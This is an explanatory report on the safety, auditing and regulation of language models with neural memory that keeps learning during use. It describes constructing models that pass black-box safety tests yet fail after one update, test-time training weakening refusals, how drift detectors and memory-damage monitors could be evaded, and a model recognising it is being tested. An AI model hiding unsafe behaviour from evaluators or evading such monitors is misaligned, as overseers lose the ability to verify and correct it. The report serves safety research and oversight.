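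A fixed size doesn't limit how large the stored numbers can become, though forgetting can. If each write changes a number by at most $s$, and the program removes at least a share $\alpha$ of the old value each time, then a number that starts at zero can never exceed

$$s + (1-\alpha)s + (1-\alpha)^2 s + \dots = \frac{s}{\alpha}$$

With $s = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the limit is 10. In Titans, however, the slow weights set the forgetting rate for each token, and that rate can be close to zero, so the design does not guarantee such a limit. Even with a limit, a small change in the memory could determine whether the model refuses or complies.

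Neural memory could also help with safety. The LessWrong post suggests that some stored activations may be easier to interpret than a model's other internal numbers, because each corresponds to a particular piece of text. A developer who noticed the model responding badly to a new situation could also correct it quickly instead of waiting for the next version.

The comparison with context works best when the operator resets the memory after each text. It is still formally correct for a memory that lasts for months, but it is less reassuring because the relevant context is far longer than anything in the tests. The comparison also leaves out who supplied the text. A user can usually see the conversation that led to an answer in an ordinary chat, but when users share a memory, the text that led to the answer may have come from a stranger.

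### Identical behaviour, different updates

A more basic limit is that behavioural tests can't fully determine how a model will respond to a separate update made after them. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved that two models can give the same answer to every possible question and still react differently to the same training step.

The theorem concerns a list of forbidden pairs, each consisting of an input and an output that the model must not give, such as a question about bombs and usable instructions. A model is called aligned here if it produces none of these pairs. It is robust to a set of training examples if it still produces none after one gradient step on those examples, whatever the size of the step. The theorem proves that, under mild technical conditions, an aligned model isn't necessarily robust. It also proves that a black-box test, in which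 testers see only inputs and outputs, can't certify robustness even with unlimited questions.

The proof uses the fact that different weights can compute the same function. Suppose a network ends in two linear layers with matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$. Bakman and colleagues insert an invertible matrix $A$ and its inverse between them:

$$f(x) = W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 A^{-1})(A W_1)\,x$$

Since $A^{-1}A$ is the identity matrix, the output stays the same for every input. But the two layers' weights are now $W_2 A^{-1}$ and $A W_1$. Each layer's gradient depends on the other layer's weights, so the next training step has a different effect.

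A network with two inputs and one output is enough to show this. Let

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = (1,\ 0), \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The original network returns the first of its two input numbers. In the altered network, the first matrix is $A$ and the second is $(1, -3)$. Their product is $(1, 0)$, so this network also returns the first number.

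Both networks then take one gradient step on the same harmless example, which says that the input $(1, 0)$ should return 2. The loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1. In the altered network, the step changes the matrices to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 3 \\ -0.3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad (1.1,\ -3)$$

and their product is $(2.11,\ 0.3)$. In the original network, the product after the step is $(1.21,\ 0)$.

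| Input | Both networks before the step | Original network after | Altered network after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the training example | 1 | 1.21 | 2.11 |
| (0, 10), never used in training | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If 3 is a forbidden answer to the input $(0, 10)$, both networks pass every test before the update, but only the original one passes afterwards. With $-3$ instead of 3 in the matrix $A$, the altered network would return $-3$. In the full proof, Bakman and colleagues show how to choose $A$ so that a given input produces any chosen forbidden output. They also show that the number of forbidden answers a network can hide this way can grow in proportion to its number of hidden units.

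The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that they are common. Bakman and colleagues deliberately made fragile versions of two language models, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights and Mistral with 7 billion. The fragile Llama gave safe answers to 95.4 per cent of harmful requests on one benchmark. This fell to 8.5 per cent after a single training step on 32 ordinary instructions. When the step used school mathematics problems instead, the figure was still 92.3 per cent, so not every update made the model fail, even though it was built to.

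The unmodified models hardly changed. Llama gave safe answers to 97.5 per cent of the same requests before the update and to between 97.3 and 98.7 per cent afterwards, depending on the training material. Mistral's largest drop was from 85.2 to 78.6 per cent. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces such extreme fragility, though they think milder forms may occur naturally.

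The theorem also doesn't fully fit Titans, because it assumes that testers see the model only before the update. Titans updates its memory as it reads, so testers cause updates simply by entering text. If two Titans models gave the same answers after every possible series of texts, they would also agree after every possible memory update. Real testers can try only a tiny fraction of these texts, so the sampling problem remains, but this doesn't prove that testing can't work.

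The theorem applies in full to updates that testers can't cause by entering text. If an operator merges the day's memories into the slow weights every night, for example, no amount of questioning in the evening could certify the next morning's model. A developer with access to the weights can instead run the merge first and test the result. Before the first release, the developer could do this only with sample material, because the users' texts wouldn't exist yet.

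### Training on nothing but the question

Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, tested how much ordinary models change when nobody has prepared them to fail. They had seven models train on a user's question before answering it. A program took one to ten gradient steps to make the words of the question more predictable to the model, generated the answers, and then restored the original weights. The training material contained no harmful answers.

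The test used 50 harmful requests and generated ten answers to each. A request counted as a failure if another language model judged at least one of the ten answers harmful. This measure is strict, because a model that complies with a request only once in 50 tries on average still has a $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18 per cent, chance of failing on it.

When the steps changed only an adapter, the average failure rate across the seven models rose from 4 to 17 per cent. The table shows six models' failure rates by number of steps. The program changed all the weights of the first three models and only an adapter for the other three.

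| Model | No training | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 8 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 10 | 18 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Llama3, 8 billion | 2 | 0 | 24 | 20 | 22 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama3, 70 billion | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 |

The two largest models barely changed. Llama3 70B never failed on more than 8 per cent of requests, and Qwen3 32B never failed on more than 2 per cent. Each request counts for 2 percentage points, so the increase for Llama3 70B was only two requests. Larger models may be more resistant, but Antonelli and colleagues reused training settings from smaller models for these two and didn't tune them separately. They also tried the method on two models through a commercial fine-tuning service, one of them with 120 billion weights, and found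 no failures.

In three of the six models, the failure rate was highest after one training step and then fell, so more training didn't steadily make the models less safe. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that the models went back to refusing. Antonelli and colleagues counted garbled answers as safe, and further steps on a single question may have produced more of them.

Failure rates rose much further when someone deliberately chose harmful training material, so Antonelli and colleagues also propose a detector that a provider could run after each update.

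This experiment supports the audit claim better than the theorem does, because it used ordinary models and no harmful training material. A developer who tested the smaller models only with frozen weights would have underestimated how often they comply when they train on the question first. But the developer could have discovered this before release by turning on this training during the tests, because the weights return to their original values after every answer and there is no long history to reproduce.

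### What carries over to neural memory

The studies by Bakman and colleagues and by Antonelli and colleagues both changed general weights or adapters, not Titans-style modules. Two differences suggest the effect would be smaller in Titans. Its slow weights, which presumably hold most of what the model learned about refusing, stay fixed. An outer loop also trained the whole model to work with a changing memory, which the models in the two studies were not trained to do.

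Training may not prepare a model to keep refusing harmful requests once its memory has changed. Developers usually teach a model to predict text first and to refuse harmful requests later. If the memory is empty or nearly empty during the later stage, the model learns to refuse only in that state. Developers could avoid this by filling the memory with varied histories during both safety training and testing.

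Other designs offer some evidence that a memory can influence such behaviour. Instructions stored in Bennett and colleagues' version of MemoryLLM changed what the model refused, and the fast weights that Fu and colleagues swapped between conversations shifted their model's preference between answers. In both cases, researchers had given the model an instruction or rule to store, whereas the concern in the Oxford essay is that refusals could weaken after months of ordinary conversation.

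A direct test would give the model ordinary histories of increasing length, save the memory after each one, and ask the same harmful questions each time. For comparison, an ordinary transformer of similar size, with the same safety training, would read the same histories in its context. If both models became less likely to refuse by about the same amount, the problem would be long histories, and long-context tests would be the right remedy. If only the model with neural memory changed, the memory would need separate tests.

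## What checks could work while the system is in use?

After release, an operator can reset a neural memory exactly and can rebuild some kinds exactly from saved text. Checks for warning signs in the model or its input take less computation, but they have passed only small tests. None of those tests used a memory that an operator had kept for months.

### Resetting to the starting state

A reset restores the memory state to the values it had before the model read anything. The model forgets what it had stored there, but a reset otherwise requires very few resources, because the operator only has to keep one copy of the starting state. Antonelli and colleagues describe resets as standard practice in test-time training.

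The reset has to cover every store, including the attention cache in a hybrid model and the carried-over surprise in Titans.

An operator who wants some persistence can reset the memory less often. A memory that is reset every Monday never contains more than a week of conversation, and testers can imitate a week far more easily than a year. But a reset can't undo answers the model has already given.

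### Rebuilding a memory from saved text

An operator who has saved the text can replay it by running the update rule over it again from the starting state. If the result equals the memory in use, the text accounts for everything the memory contains. A mismatch suggests missing text, a software fault or tampering. The operator can also replay the text with one passage left out at a time to find which passage led to a bad answer.

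*Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* tests replay on Kimi Linear, a released model with 48 billion weights that has 20 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 7 of ordinary attention. In each of 80 invented conversations, the program went back to a saved checkpoint, skipped one record and processed the rest again. The result matched a fresh run without the record in every number compared, including the fast weights, the attention caches and the scores of all possible next tokens. Replay also gave exact matches in Qwen3.5, Mamba-2 and two other models with fixed-size memories. No similar test of Titans or MemoryLLM appears to exist.

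Exact matches depend on identical arithmetic. Computers round after each step, so the order of additions can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, $1{,}000 + 4$ rounds back to 1,000, and so does adding another 4. If the machine adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The Kimi experiments kept the number format and the order of processing the same. A commercial service may change its chips or process requests in varying groups. It would then have to accept small mismatches, and someone who tampered with the memory could hide a small change among them.

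On the Mac Studio used for these experiments, the model took 1.32 milliseconds to read a token. At 10,000 tokens a day, replaying a year of one person's conversations would take about 80 minutes. Checkpoints shorten the replay but take up storage. The table shows the trade-off for deleting a record from a conversation with 128 records. The storage figures leave out the attention caches, and all the times except the first are estimates.

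| Checkpoints kept | Storage (GiB) | Average replay time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One per record | 5.22 | 3.49 |
| Every 16th | 0.36 | 3.89 |
| Every 32nd | 0.20 | 4.31 |
| Only the oldest | 0.08 | 6.89 |

Privacy sets a stricter limit than storage. An operator who promises to delete conversations after 30 days can't rebuild a year-old memory from the beginning. The operator could start from a 30-day-old checkpoint, but nobody could verify what went into the memory before that.

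### Deleting one person's data

If each user has a separate memory, the operator can delete that user's file and its backups. If many users share a memory, wiping it deletes everyone's data, and removing one person's data is hard because their writes overlap with other people's.

Purely additive memories are the exception. In the two-number example, the additive rule left the memory at $(2.6, 0.8)$ after the writes at keys A and B. Subtracting the first write, $(2, 0)$, gives $(0.6, 0.8)$, which is exactly what the memory would contain if that write had never happened. *Kathleen Remembers* (2026) tests this kind of subtraction in a model that stored five facts at a time. Accuracy on the deleted fact fell from 82.5 to 4.3 per cent, close to the chance level of 3.8, while accuracy on the other four was 84.1 per cent. The program could calculate what to subtract using only the text of the fact,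 because the keys in this design don't depend on anything the model read earlier.

In most language models, later writes to memory depend on earlier ones, so subtracting a fact's original change to the memory may not remove all of its effects. Suppose the memory is a single number, which is 2 after the model reads the fact and would be 1 without it. If the next sentence adds 1 when the fact is in memory but would add 0 otherwise, the memory ends at 3 instead of 1. Subtracting the original difference of 1 leaves 2, but the memory should be 1.

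*Exact Record Omission* measures this error in Kimi Linear. Another 4,096 tokens after the model read a record, its fast weights still differed by 4.5 per cent from those of a model that had never read it. Subtracting the change the record had first made to the weights increased the difference to 27.5 per cent, because later updates had altered that change. Carrying the change forward through every later update before subtracting it still left a difference of 4.4 per cent.

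The record contained an invented code in 40 of the conversations. The table shows how often the model still produced this code after each kind of deletion, and how well an attacker could detect that the code had been there. The attacker already suspected the right code and could see the probability the model assigned to it. A detection score of 1 means perfect detection, and 0.5 means the attacker did no better than guessing.

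| Method | Model gives the code (out of 40) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 40 | 1.00 |
| Telling the model to forget the record | 33 | 1.00 |
| Hiding the record from attention | 0 | 0.74 |
| Hiding it and subtracting the carried-forward difference | 0 | 0.52 |
| Replay without the record | 0 | 0.50 |

Every method preserved the model's answers about other records. Combining hiding and subtracting came close to replay, but the sample was small and the attacker used only three fixed questions.

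Work on other systems also favours recomputation. *ADE* (2026) studies world models, which predict how an environment will change and keep a running memory of it. It treats everything after a deleted step as contaminated until the next reset, and recomputes the memory from the last clean point. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) extends replay to agents that use tools. The method requires a log of everything the agent observed, a record of where each item came from, and snapshots of the agent's environment.

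Replay doesn't remove later copies of a deleted item. If a user repeats a deleted password in a later message, the program will store it again unless someone deletes that message too. Replay also leaves the assistant's recorded replies unchanged, even if the deleted item influenced them.

Deleting something from a shared memory requires running everyone's later text through the model again. Suppose 1,000 people each write 10,000 tokens a day into one memory. At the speed measured for Kimi Linear, replaying a single day takes 3.7 hours, so deleting something from a month ago would take more than four days on that machine. The operator could save time by handling several deletion requests in one replay, but would still have to keep everyone's text.

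Some designs avoid the overlap by giving each item its own place. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) proposes keeping information about individual training examples in an external memory, so that deleting an example doesn't change the main weights. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, added a memory with separate rows to Google's Gemma 3 and recorded which rows belonged to each exchange. The model revealed fewer of an exchange's answers when its rows were deleted than when the model was told to forget them. An attacker could still tell the edited memory from one that had never stored the exchange, perhaps because the exchange had influenced the remaining rows. MemoryLLM's pool probably has the same weakness.

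### Testing saved states again

Testers have to guess before release what users' histories will look like, but after release an operator can copy real memory states, ask each copy one of the safety questions, and discard it once it answers. The test doesn't change the user's memory, which addresses the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's worry that a system might learn to pass its evaluations.

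This check would show whether the memory had weakened the model's refusals on the questions asked, but it would miss problems that appear only with other questions. The model might also detect that it is being tested, since a question about weapons would stand out after a year of conversations about cooking.

The following cost estimate is illustrative. It assumes that:

- a service has 1 million users, each with a separate memory;
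- one state takes up 41.4 MiB, the size of a Kimi Linear checkpoint without the attention caches;
- the operator saves one state per user per day and tests it with 200 questions;
- each question and its answer take 500 tokens, at 1.32 milliseconds per token.

| Per day | All 1 million users | A random 300 users |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for saved states | 39 TiB | 12 GiB |
| Test runs | 200 million | 60,000 |
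| Tokens processed | 100 billion | 30 million |
| Computing time on one machine | 1,530 days | 11 hours |

To test every user, the operator would need about 1,530 Mac Studios running day and night. Data-centre hardware is faster, but if each user processes 10,000 tokens a day, the tests would still need ten times as much computation as the service itself. Grading the answers would add more work, and so would the grader's mistakes. A grader that wrongly marks one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful would raise 20,000 false alarms a day.

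Testing 300 users a day takes little compute, and after 30 days the operator has tested 9,000 memory states. By then, a failure that affects one user in 1,000 would almost certainly have appeared at least once, but the operator still wouldn't know which untested users it affects. Saved states also need protection, because they can reveal private facts. No published study appears to have run such tests on a Titans-style memory or a MemoryLLM pool.

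### Limits on distance from the tested state

An operator could decide which states to test by measuring how far each has moved. The Oxford essay proposes "drift bounds", which would keep a deployed model within a measurable distance of the version that testers examined and trigger new tests if it went further. The essay says that none of its proposals, including this one, is fully developed.

Checking only the size of a change in the weights can be misleading. In the example with two networks that behave identically before an update, the weights differ by about 4.2 (the square root of the sum of the squared differences). The training step that made the altered network give a forbidden answer moved its weights by only 0.33. A check with a limit of 1 would have flagged the harmless difference and missed the harmful update.

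An operator could also limit the memory's length by scaling down any memory that exceeds the limit. If the limit is 2.5, a memory of $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, becomes $(1.5, 2)$. This would stop the numbers from growing without bound, but in this example it would also halve every value the memory returns, whether harmful or useful.

### Measuring a change in behaviour

A better measure is how much the model's answers have changed. Antonelli and colleagues propose a detector for test-time training that measures this with perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a text higher probability. The provider keeps a private set of 100 harmful requests, each paired with the opening words of an answer that complies. If an update lowers the perplexity of these openings, the model is probably more likely to comply with harmful requests than before.

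For each pair $i$, the program subtracts the perplexity after the update from the perplexity before it. It then divides the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops:

$$D_i = \text{PPL}_{\text{before},i} - \text{PPL}_{\text{after},i}, \qquad d = \frac{\text{mean}(D)}{\text{sd}(D)}$$

With drops of 2, 4 and 6, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so $d = 2$. The provider flags the update if $d$ exceeds a threshold, which was between 0.56 and 0.91 depending on the model. The program also measures the change on 100 ordinary mathematics questions, but the decision doesn't depend on it.

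Antonelli and colleagues tested the detector on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. Some updates used harmful examples, while others used ordinary instructions or mathematics problems. The detector caught all the harmful updates and wrongly flagged at most 2 per cent of the harmless ones. It required two extra forward passes over the private sets.

After setting the thresholds, Antonelli and colleagues had only about 50 harmful and 50 harmless updates per model left for the test, so a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent means one false alarm. A detector that misses 6 per cent of harmful updates would still have about a 5 per cent chance of catching all 50. The harmful updates also came from training material chosen to make the model comply, so the results don't show whether the detector would notice the weaker effect of training on the question alone.

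Antonelli and colleagues doubt that their detector would withstand an attacker who adapts to it. An attacker could probably evade it by learning or guessing the private requests, or by keeping the model's perplexity on similar requests steady while training it. They regard the detector as a first step and call for methods that keep a model safe while its weights change.

Nobody appears to have tried the detector on neural memory, but it needs only the model's probabilities before and after a change, so an operator could run it on copies of a Titans memory or a MemoryLLM pool. If the memory changes every day, the operator should always compare its current state with one that testers have examined. If the operator compared it only with the previous day's state, each drop in a long series of small ones could stay below the threshold.

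### Detecting inputs that damage memory

A recurrent memory has a fixed size, and the model updates it token by token. Some inputs can make it lose what it has stored. Researchers have built two detectors for these inputs and measured both by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged inputs that are harmful with the share of harmful inputs that the detector flags. A perfect score is 100 per cent.

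*CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) screens documents before the main model reads them. A separate Mamba model processes the document, and a classifier checks the Mamba model's activations at each token for unusual patterns. The paper tests this method on 2,483 résumés, each in three versions: one clean, one with harmful insertions, and one with harmless insertions in the same places.

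CLASP scored 99.3 per cent at telling harmful documents from the rest when the test used the same kinds of harmful insertion as the training. It scored 96.9 per cent on average when training left out one insertion at a time. When training left out a whole group of similar insertions, it scored 91.6 per cent, and 82.2 per cent for the hardest group. CLASP processes 1,032 tokens per second and needs less than 4 gigabytes of graphics memory, so an average résumé takes a little over a second.

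Le Mercier and colleagues used only résumés and 15 different insertions, and they didn't test attackers who knew about the detector. Semicolons and the word "I" often caused false alarms, which could disadvantage applicants with certain writing styles. The researchers therefore recommend that a person check flagged documents.

*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) monitors the model itself. At every token, it estimates how much of the old memory the next update will keep, and a classifier looks for suspicious patterns across all layers. On 500 prompts to a Mamba model with 130 million weights, half of them harmful, SpectralGuard scored 96.1 per cent. It missed 5 harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 15 harmless ones. Against an attacker who knew how it worked, the score fell to 84.2 per cent, with false alarms on 10 per cent of harmless prompts. Monitoring a single layer gave a score of only 61.9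 per cent, even without such an attacker. On Zamba2, a hybrid with attention, SpectralGuard scored 89.1 per cent.

SpectralGuard's monitoring slows the model by about 15 per cent. Bonetto's guarantee that it catches every effective attack depends on the assumption that an attack can destroy memory only by lowering the quantity SpectralGuard measures. Bonetto acknowledges that this assumption is unproven and that other kinds of attack may exist.

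Harmful prompts would also be much rarer in practice than in the tests. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the detector wrongly flags 6 per cent of the rest, it will raise about 60 false alarms for each harmful prompt.

Neither detector has a published test on Titans or MemoryLLM. Titans computes a forgetting rate for every token, which an operator could easily log, but a high rate may only mean that the text has changed subject. The detectors also check for damage to the memory, so they could miss a stored instruction that makes the model more willing to comply but leaves the memory intact.

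### Keeping the safety-relevant parts fixed

The Oxford essay also suggests separating the parts of a model that carry its safety behaviour from the parts that learn. Titans and MemoryLLM already partly do this by freezing their slow weights, but instructions stored in one version of MemoryLLM still changed which requests it refused.

A design can also limit how much the memory affects the output. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) describes a classifier whose memory has one row of numbers for each class. The frozen network computes a score $z_c$ for class $c$, and the memory adds a correction:

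$$\hat{z}_c = z_c + \beta\,(k \cdot m_c)$$

Here $k$ is a key of length 1, $m_c$ is the row for that class and $\beta$ sets the memory's influence. The program limits each row to a maximum length $r$, so the memory can move any score by at most $\beta r$ and the gap between two scores by at most $2\beta r$. With $\beta r = 0.5$, for example, no memory state could reverse a decision in which the frozen network's two best scores differ by more than 1.

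The memory learns only from the frozen network's confident predictions, so it can't reinforce its own mistakes. With the memory switched off, the classifier gives exactly the frozen network's answers. To delete a class, the program sets that class's row to zero after every update. This can't delete one person's data separately, because each row combines information from every example of its class.

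Titans offers no such guarantee, because its memory's output passes through further layers, where a small change can have a large effect. A developer could build a language model whose memory only adjusts the final scores within a fixed limit, but that memory would probably be much less useful. A developer could also leave the decision about dangerous requests to a separate model that has no lasting memory. CLASP, for example, judges each document without access to the main model's memory. Such a filter doesn't change after testing, but it may miss a request that is dangerous only in combination with something the user said months ago.

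## What do regulators require of systems that keep learning?

Regulators in the EU and the US generally let a product change after release without a new review if its maker has set the limits of the change beforehand. The laws discussed here don't mention neural memory, so applying them to it takes interpretation, but the EU's AI Act does have a rule for systems that continue to learn.

### When a change creates a new product

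The AI Act's strictest requirements cover high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before release, the provider (usually the company that sells the system) must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets requirements including accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. *Article 43* requires a new assessment after any substantial modification, even if the same customer keeps using the system.

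A hiring tool's compliance could well be affected if its memory gradually led it to rank older applicants lower, but would hardly be affected if the memory only stored a recruiter's preference for short summaries.

Article 43 also exempts some changes to high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider pre-determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, which explains the purpose of the rule, adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes then. It describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which is broad enough to include a Titans-style memory.

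The word "pre-determined" makes the exemption hard to apply, because nobody can determine in advance what a memory will contain after a year of conversations. On a strict reading, the exemption would cover very little of what the memory does, while a looser reading would only require the provider to determine in advance how much the system's behaviour may change.

Schnurr (2026) supports the looser reading in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*. He argues that performance changes from user interactions can fall under the exemption if the provider anticipated and assessed them and they stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. This is one scholar's interpretation, and the Commission is still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

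On this reading, the provider of a hiring tool could commit to keeping the slow weights fixed and resetting each memory after a year. It could also promise that no memory will move any score on 500 test applications by more than 5 points out of 100. The classifier in *Learning with Unlearning* guarantees such a limit by design, but with Titans the provider would have to measure how much each memory moves the scores.

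Small changes can also add up. If a memory lowers the tool's accuracy by half a percentage point each month, the tool loses six points in a year, though no single month's drop looks serious. Schnurr suggests that regulators could require a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification. He also wants routine updates to stay exempt, and warns that the check would add to companies' compliance costs. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition of substantial modification, though he takes sole responsibility for its conclusions.

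### Who checks, and what they can see

Under Article 43, the provider carries out the assessment itself for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring. The maker of the hiring tool would therefore set its own limits for the memory and judge whether they were adequate, although the authorities could ask for the documentation later.

Some other systems need an outside examiner, called a notified body. According to the *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, this body can demand access to the trained model and its parameters only when other ways of checking have proved insufficient. That access wouldn't include any user's memory.

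According to the guideline, assessments of medical devices in Spain have typically taken 6 to 12 months and now take up to 18. A memory that lasts a year could therefore expire before its assessment was finished. The exemption matters a great deal because a new assessment for every changed memory would be unworkable.

The exemption doesn't remove the provider's other duties. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lifecycle. For systems that continue to learn, it also requires providers to reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A Titans-style memory could easily create a feedback loop, because the model's own answers are part of its input. If the hiring tool unfairly rejects an applicant and the memory stores the rejection, the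 tool may be more likely to reject the next similar applicant.

Neural memory also blurs the Act's distinction between training data and input data. Article 3 defines training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", and input data as data from which the system produces an output. A sentence typed into a Titans model is arguably both. If regulators treated conversations as training data, the Act's quality rules for such data might apply to them. But those rules cover the data sets a provider uses to develop a system, which suggests that they apply only to data from before release.

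### Dates after the 2026 amendments

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The Omnibus did not change the definition of substantial modification or the exemption for learning systems. It also did not postpone Article 43, but that article has little effect until the requirements it refers to apply.

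The high-risk rules will cover systems already on the market before these dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether learning counts as a change of design. The most natural reading is that the update rule is part of the design but the memory state is not. If so, a private company could start selling a hiring tool with neural memory in November 2027 and let the memories change for years without having to meet the high-risk requirements.

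### General-purpose models

Memory alone doesn't make an everyday chatbot high-risk. The model behind it comes under separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. These rules don't require a conformity assessment, so there is no assessed version to compare a changed memory against. Schnurr sees this as a gap in the rules on modification, particularly when employees gradually start using a general assistant for high-risk work such as comparing job candidates.

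Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, explains that anything the original provider does to develop a model further, even after release, is part of that model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The provider must still keep its documentation up to date.

A different company that modifies the model can become a provider itself, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original training. One person's memory would fall far below that threshold. At 10,000 tokens a day, it would process 3.65 million tokens in a year, while Meta trained its 8-billion-weight Sparse Delta Memory model on 1.1 trillion. Even if each token took as much computation in use as in training, the memory would use about 1/300,000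 of the original amount. A million such users would together use about three times the original amount, so it would matter whether regulators counted a company's memories together.

Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, providers of the most powerful models should update their safety report if they have reason to believe that a change has materially undermined the report's case for accepting the model's risks. A new memory feature could do that if it gave the model dangerous capabilities, but a stored detail about one user's car could not.

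### Planned changes to medical devices in the US

In the US, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the maker submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, and changes that follow the authorised plan need no further submission.

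The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI asks for three things in such a plan:

- a description of the specific changes the maker intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with criteria that each change must meet;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they could affect one another.

The maker should also state whether changes will happen automatically and whether all devices will change in the same way. The guidance considers devices that adapt separately to one clinic or one patient, so it does not in principle rule out a separate memory for each patient. But the maker would have to define acceptable changes and a way to test them before knowing what data each memory would receive.

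An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 together with a plan for later modifications. Under the plan, the maker tests each change against set criteria, so the software improves in approved steps rather than learning continuously from each examination. This software is much easier to check than a memory that changes with every sentence, because the maker can finish testing each version before anyone uses it.

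### California's law on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model of this size or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but large developers must explain in a published safety framework how they decide when a modification is big enough to require a new report. They don't have to hire an outside auditor.

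A developer that added lasting memory to a released model might have to publish a new report, depending on its own criteria. A change in one user's memory would probably not require one, because the developer has not released a modified version to anyone. But developers must report critical safety incidents whether or not they have updated the model, so serious harm could still bring the memory to the authorities' attention. New York largely modelled the final version of its RAISE Act on California's law, so the same question will probably arise there.

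### One memory under three regimes

Suppose a company sells an assistant whose slow weights stay fixed. Each user has a Titans-style memory that starts from the state the company tested and changes with every conversation. The company erases this memory after a year. The table separates the legal rule from how it would probably apply.

| Where and how people use it | Legal rule | Probable interpretation |
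|---|---|---|
| General chat in the EU | The general-purpose rules cover the model; the high-risk rules depend on the system's intended purpose | Changes in memory don't create a new model |
| Hiring in the EU, for a tool first sold after 2 December 2027 | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose requires a new assessment | Ordinary learning is exempt if the provider set and assessed limits for it |
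| A medical device in the US | A significant change needs a new review unless it follows an authorised plan | The maker needs a plan for automatic changes that differ between patients |
| A frontier model in California | A new or substantially modified model requires a report | Adding the memory feature may require a report, but one user's memory probably doesn't |

In the hiring case, if the memory in one recruiter's copy out of a million exceeds the limits, it is unclear whether the provider would have to reassess the whole product or only that copy. The Omnibus refers to "individual units" of a system in its rules for older products, which gives some support for treating each copy separately, but it wasn't written with memories in mind. Either way, a reset would return the copy to the state the provider originally assessed.

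But the provider would first have to discover the problem, and testing a daily sample of memories would probably miss the one recruiter. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, and the Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on planning that monitoring. The guidance could clarify whether testing a sample is enough.

### Responsibility when users change the system

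Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, argues that learning during use would undermine regulation that treats a model as a finished product. Laws such as the AI Act and SB 53 apply stricter rules to models based on the amount of computation used to train them. If a model could gain abilities during use, that figure and any audit done before release would become less reliable guides to what it can do. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a model that gradually becomes better at helping with biological weapons because a pharmaceutical company or university laboratory uses it for legitimate research.

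He also expects disputes about liability. In his main example, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination, and another company adapts the model for insurance. An insurance agent then uses it for some time and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but probably lacked the expertise to prevent it, which the developer had, though it no longer controlled the model. The company that adapted the model could also be responsible. Today, AI companies usually have both the expertise and the control, which makes them an obvious target for regulation.

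Wilf-Townsend acknowledges that all this is speculative. Learning during use may never become common, or it may amount only to better memory or a longer context window. That caution fits Titans fairly well, since the small experiment by Di Nepi and colleagues leaves little reason to expect a Titans-style memory to turn a harmless model into a weapons expert. Wilf-Townsend's insurance example is harder to dismiss, because a model can discriminate without new skills, by remembering a biased pattern and applying it to the next client.

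Under the AI Act, another company or a professional user that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on a provider's duties. The amended Article 25 then requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. It's doubtful that an insurance agent "makes" a modification merely by using the product as intended. The text doesn't settle who is responsible for changes that the system's own update rule produces in normal use, but the more reasonable interpretation is that the original provider remains responsible, since it chose to let the system learn.

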